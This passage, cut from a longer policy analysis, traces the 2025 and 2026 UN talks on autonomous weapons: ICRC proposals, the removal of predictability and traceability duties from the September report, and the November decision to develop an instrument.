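- paragraph 38 and paragraph 39 covered the weapon's whole life, including tests in realistic and variable surroundings, and required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable.

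Paragraph 39 also required traceability and explainability. Traceability means that investigators can reconstruct afterwards which data, software and human decisions led to a strike.

The ICRC's 2021 formula covers unpredictable design and unpredictable use in a single prohibition. The July draft split this into a prohibition on use and duties on design and testing. The ICRC was content with the split and wrote that paragraph 32 and the last part of paragraph 39 together put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

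The two approaches would treat most weapons alike. A commander who releases a simple munition over a town without checking the traffic cannot anticipate what it will strike, so both the ICRC's formula and paragraph 32 forbid the attack. A weapon that rewrites its targeting rules in flight would fail paragraph 39 during development, and its user would breach paragraph 32 almost anywhere civilians might be.

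The ICRC's formula might prohibit a weapon with an excellent test record because nobody can explain its choices. The July draft would let a commander use that weapon wherever the tests gave him good grounds to anticipate its effects, although the state that built it would have neglected its duty to make it explainable. The draft's result seems better, since a lack of explanation does most harm when it leaves people unable to predict what the weapon will do. The draft was less satisfactory in tying paragraph 32 to what humanitarian law already requires, because states that disagree about how certain an attacker must be could all have accepted the paragraph and gone on disagreeing.

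### What the ICRC asked for in August

In August the ICRC urged governments to keep the July draft as a baseline and proposed two additions. The first would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted words closely follow the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned them. A crewed tank would remain a permissible target because the profile represents the vehicle.

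The ICRC repeated its concern about surrendering and wounded soldiers and added two concerns beyond the battlefield. Police forces might acquire the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them. The argument about police is strong, because a rule that covered only armed conflict would not stop a government from buying sentry guns for its borders or prisons. The argument about criminals is weaker, because a ban on production would leave fewer finished weapons to steal but would do little to restrict the supply of civilian computers and cheap airframes like those Russia has used to build its drones.

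The second addition would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These are less likely than other targets to be civilian objects when struck.

According to the ICRC, earlier drafts had contained this limit. Under the December 2025 text, states were to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects", a slightly different limit. The term in the law of war is "military objectives", which include a bridge the enemy is about to cross. "Military objects" suggests things made for war and so probably excludes the bridge, but a government could have argued otherwise. The July draft contained neither expression, leaving only the general rule that a target must be a military objective at the time.

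The ICRC thought the July draft already dealt with unpredictable weapons, so in August it did not propose another paragraph against them. It listed paragraph 32 among the elements that states had to retain.

### The last two days of the Group's talks

On the morning of Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair presented a revised draft. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records his reasons for removing a paragraph on manufacturing and related activities. Under the December version of that paragraph, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law. Some delegations could not accept the word "shall", which belongs in treaties, and the chair feared that "should" would make existing obligations look optional.

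The chair faced a real dilemma, but the deletion removed most of the text's safeguards against badly designed weapons, because a prohibition on use takes effect only after a state has paid for a weapon and trained people to rely on it. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted it.

The duty of predictability was still in the draft that Thursday. The chair acknowledged that some delegations objected to the paragraph's terms because humanitarian law does not use them and states interpret them differently. He had kept the terms because many other delegations attached great importance to the paragraph, and had added an explanation of what they required. One delegation said that predictability, explainability and traceability made the text more legally consistent, according to a United Nations transcript. Another United Nations transcript shows that the chair removed the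 word "adequate" from part of the draft's provisions on testing because delegations found it ambiguous. Removing it may not have helped, since no weapon is perfectly predictable and a qualifier like "adequate" allows for that.

The chair also made a change that drew less attention. The December text had asked states to ensure that the people in charge understand a weapon's anticipated effects. The chair thought understanding was difficult to ensure, so the new draft asked states to ensure that the effects can be understood. A weapon with a clear manual that its crew had not read would meet the new requirement but not the old one.

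The first reactions were positive. South Korea said the Group had reached its destination, and Canada and France could accept the text as it stood. Brazil and Switzerland warned against diluting it any further. The United States said its main remaining concern was legal accuracy, and it wanted the text to state legal principles correctly and clearly mark anything that was not a legal principle. Predictability and traceability are not established principles of the law of war, so this standard left them open to challenge.

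By Friday night, the text no longer mentioned the need for predictability, reliability and traceability. At the preparatory meeting the next week, Brazil, Cuba, Ireland and Norway regretted this omission from the adopted report, and Mexico said it would have liked better guarantees of predictability. Brazil also said the report failed to recognise that the law already prohibits weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. The ICRC said that a prohibition of unpredictable autonomous weapons had found broad support throughout the talks but "was not retained in the final text".

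Brazil claimed that all earlier versions of the rolling text had referred to reliability and predictability. This is not literally true of the December 2025 version, which refers to effects that people can anticipate and understand. Ireland was more exact, tracing the words to the version of 5 June 2026, so they had been in the text for about three months before they were removed.

| Subject | December 2025 | July to early September 2026 | Adopted text, as delegations described it |
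|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Human judgement and control, with specific measures | Control and human judgment, exercised directly or indirectly |
| Use when people cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Prohibited | Prohibited in July | Prohibition not retained |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Not named; people must understand the effects | Required | Not mentioned; people must be able to understand the effects |
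| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | States to refrain | Removed on 3 September | Absent |
| Changes to mission parameters | Not by the system without human intervention, if significant | Only a human may make them | Requirement for human authorisation absent |
| Limit to inherently military targets | "Military objects" | Absent | Absent |
| Ban on weapons that target people | Absent | Absent; the ICRC proposed one | Absent |

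The rule about mission parameters seems to have disappeared within hours. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey was still stating on Friday afternoon how it interpreted a clause on human-authorised parameters. Norway later listed human authorisation of material changes to the mission and target among the measures missing from the report. Such a rule would have covered the ICRC's clearest example of an unpredictable weapon, one that changes what it attacks after people activate it.

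Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames some states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. Norway said that several measures had not matured in time, and the United States said the Group had needed longer. These explanations can both be true, because a delegation that objects on the last evening can also say that no time is left to settle its objection. Delegates negotiated the central paragraphs in informal meetings, so the public transcripts do not show who asked for each deletion.

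These deletions do not make unpredictable weapons lawful. Panama insisted that nobody could interpret the elements in a way that conflicts with existing prohibitions of indiscriminate weapons and attacks. However, a consensus report that included paragraph 32 would have been good evidence for the ICRC's argument that much of its proposed prohibition follows from law that states have already accepted. A government that disagrees can now point out that the Group considered such a paragraph and left it out.

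### What remains in the September report

The adopted report contains an agreed description of the weapons under discussion, which the Group had sought for years. The chair put an interpretation of the description on record before the Group adopted the report. The description is based on what a system can do, and the Group had declined proposals to base it on a system's primary function or its designers' purpose. A Patriot battery therefore seems to fit the description even while its crew keeps it in semi-automatic mode, because it is capable of firing without their authorisation.

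This approach stops manufacturers from avoiding the rules by calling the autonomous mode a secondary feature. It also covers many air-defence systems that armed forces have used for decades, so their owners have a reason to resist strict rules. States may still change this working description.

The report also confirms that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, sets out some control measures, and calls for human accountability and steps against bias. France saw in the report the two-tier structure that many states wanted, with prohibitions on some weapons and regulation of others. Human Rights Watch counted the restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law among the report's positive elements.

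The ICRC considered the affirmation of human judgment and accountability significant, but thought the report mostly recalled general rules when designers and commanders needed specific guidance. The Lieber Institute commentary *How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons* similarly concludes that the report does little more than restate existing law. Even the United States, which praised the result, listed "how existing IHL rules apply" among the subjects that needed more work. A commander who wanted to know whether he could launch a radar-hunting munition for two hours near a hospital would learn from the report that he must comply with the law and exercise judgment, but not how long the mission may last.

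Turkey said in its statement of 4 September that the text's references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL". It understood "must" in the text to reflect only obligations that a given state already has. It accepted the text without conceding that these were settled rules of customary law. Such rules would bind Turkey even though it has not joined Additional Protocol I. Turkey also said that the Group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

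Turkey's statement cannot settle what the text means for other states, but its reading is hard to refute because the passages that most clearly went beyond existing law had been removed or were about to be. The statement also shows why a government might fight over the wording of a non-binding document. If enough states describe a rule as existing law, courts and other governments may come to treat it as customary law.

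### The arguments over binding rules

Support for negotiations grew during 2026. Varella reports that more than 40 states backed them at the start of the March session and more than 70 by its end. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the campaigners' coalition, counted 66 CCW parties among the supporters in August. By the end of the September session, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 parties, according to Human Rights Watch. Those 70 were 55 per cent of the convention's 128 parties, enough to start negotiations in a body that decides by majority vote.

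Austria argued that without binding rules, countries would develop many different national approaches and undermine the law they all claim to follow. New Zealand wanted lasting common obligations. Ireland, Brazil and Mexico rejected another round of deliberation, and Ireland pointed out that states had already talked for more than ten years. Norway added that states could settle their remaining disagreements during negotiations. This makes some sense, because governments can keep their positions indefinitely until they have to negotiate and decide what they would give up. Panama proposed that if the Group got another mandate only to discuss, it should meet for at most five days.

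Some supporters of negotiation accepted that some rules could be non-binding. Norway aimed for a binding instrument but saw a place for practical guidelines, and Switzerland was open to combining legal and political commitments. Such a combination could suit this subject, since a treaty could ban weapons that change their own targeting rules while guidelines covered testing methods, which will change with the technology.

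Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It argued that humanitarian law already covers these weapons, that autonomy could reduce the harm they do, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Autonomy may reduce the harm some weapons do, but that cannot justify weapons whose effects nobody can estimate. And if each state chooses its own forms of control, civilians have little protection from a state that chooses inadequate ones.

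At the preparatory meeting, the United States argued for more expert work under a mandate of several years, with more sessions, subgroups on legal and technical issues, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law in practice. It had also reminded the Group that states belong to different treaties. This is a serious concern for a government that has not joined Additional Protocol I and does not want to acquire its obligations indirectly, but it is less persuasive as an objection to a new protocol, because each CCW protocol binds only the states that consent to it.

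India asked for more time to deliberate. It said that countries face different security conditions, and that rules should not stigmatise new technologies or impede legitimate research. Israel stressed that the September elements did not predetermine what would follow. China supported further development of rules within the CCW and a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not say whether the rules should be binding.

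Singapore made the most practical case for waiting. It said that many people see a binding instrument as the gold standard, but that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons did not join. However, those states can make any instrument premature by declining to join it. Singapore's argument would be stronger if it included a date or some indication of what would persuade the reluctant governments.

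The ICRC's delegate told the meeting repeatedly, in different words, that the Group's mandate was finished, and said the only sensible next step was to create the instrument for which the Group had formulated elements.

### The votes in New York and the decision in Geneva

UN General Assembly resolutions can show what most governments want, but they cannot create a treaty or instruct the CCW. In resolution 80/57, from the session that began in September 2025, the General Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, went further with a new resolution in which, according to the ICRC, 163 states called for the negotiation of an instrument.

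At least 35 of those 163 states cannot have been CCW parties, since the convention has only 128. The word "instrument" can include a political declaration, so the vote does not show that all 163 want a binding treaty. About 100 countries supported binding rules at the review conference, which opened on 16 November, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach, and any one of them could have blocked it under the consensus rule.

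The talks ran through the night into Saturday 21 November. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reports that Russia drew out the proceedings to prevent stricter limits. It also lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or were prepared to accept a protocol. Ukraine's own forces have reportedly tested autonomous weapons, which suggests that a state under attack can see such weapons as compatible with rules for them.

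Some press accounts reported that countries had agreed to develop an international pact, others that they had failed to agree on negotiations, and both are right. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, explains that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, used "elaborate" for the same task.

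Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the Group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. This goes further than the 2023 mandate, under which the Group produced only elements of an instrument. It falls short of the seven states' proposal, which would have settled at the outset that the instrument would be legally binding. The conference's Swiss president expects the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate, so states can again consider prohibiting unpredictable weapons.

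The choice between "negotiate" and "develop" has some practical importance, although delegates will argue over the wording in much the same way under either verb. A government that has agreed to negotiate a treaty must explain itself if it later refuses one, while one that has agreed only to develop an instrument can accept all of the text and still insist on a declaration instead of a treaty. The parties will again decide by consensus when the Group reports in 2028.

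Earlier talks within the CCW give some reason for hope. Norway recalled the talks of the early 2000s on explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells, in which experts met alongside the negotiators. Those talks produced a binding protocol in 2003. But that protocol mainly concerns clearing up after a war, and a military power can more easily promise to help remove old shells than to restrict weapons it hopes to use.

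Nakamitsu called the November agreement a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. She acknowledged that it fell short of Secretary-General António Guterres's goal of a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots criticised a "watered-down mandate", and Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It again asked states for binding rules to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict all others.

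### A treaty outside the convention

After the conference, the ICRC said that states "must find a way to deliver on the call by 163 states". In September it had asked specifically for a new protocol to the CCW, but the later wording does not name a forum. This leaves room for states to negotiate a treaty elsewhere, through the General Assembly or at a conference that willing governments call.

Panama had mentioned using Article 8 of the convention, an option also listed in a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore. The article allows a majority of the parties to call a conference on a new protocol at any time, without waiting for a review conference or needing consensus to begin. Adopting the protocol would still require agreement among the states taking part, so an opponent could attend and block it.

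Several governments warned against leaving the CCW, though not all for the same reason. Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and India wanted to avoid parallel sets of rules. Both would keep a veto if the talks stayed in the CCW. South Africa's warning is harder to dismiss because the country supports negotiations and has no evident interest in delay. It feared that competing processes would deepen divisions, and it valued a forum that includes states with different military capabilities. South Korea and Japan also stressed that the CCW includes the major powers.

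States completed the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW, and it reduced the number of victims even though the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined. If a majority of states negotiated a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons outside the CCW, it could likewise influence exporters, investors and allies of the states that refused it.

There are two reasons to expect less from it. By 1997 mines had injured civilians for decades in countries that were willing to sign, whereas the autonomous weapons that cause most concern belong largely to states that oppose binding rules. Violations would also be harder to prove, because an inspector can recognise a mine, but a drone that picks its own targets can look the same as one that follows an operator's choice.

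One clear advantage of an outside treaty is that its members could write stricter rules. States that wanted to restore the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit could take most of the wording from the July text.
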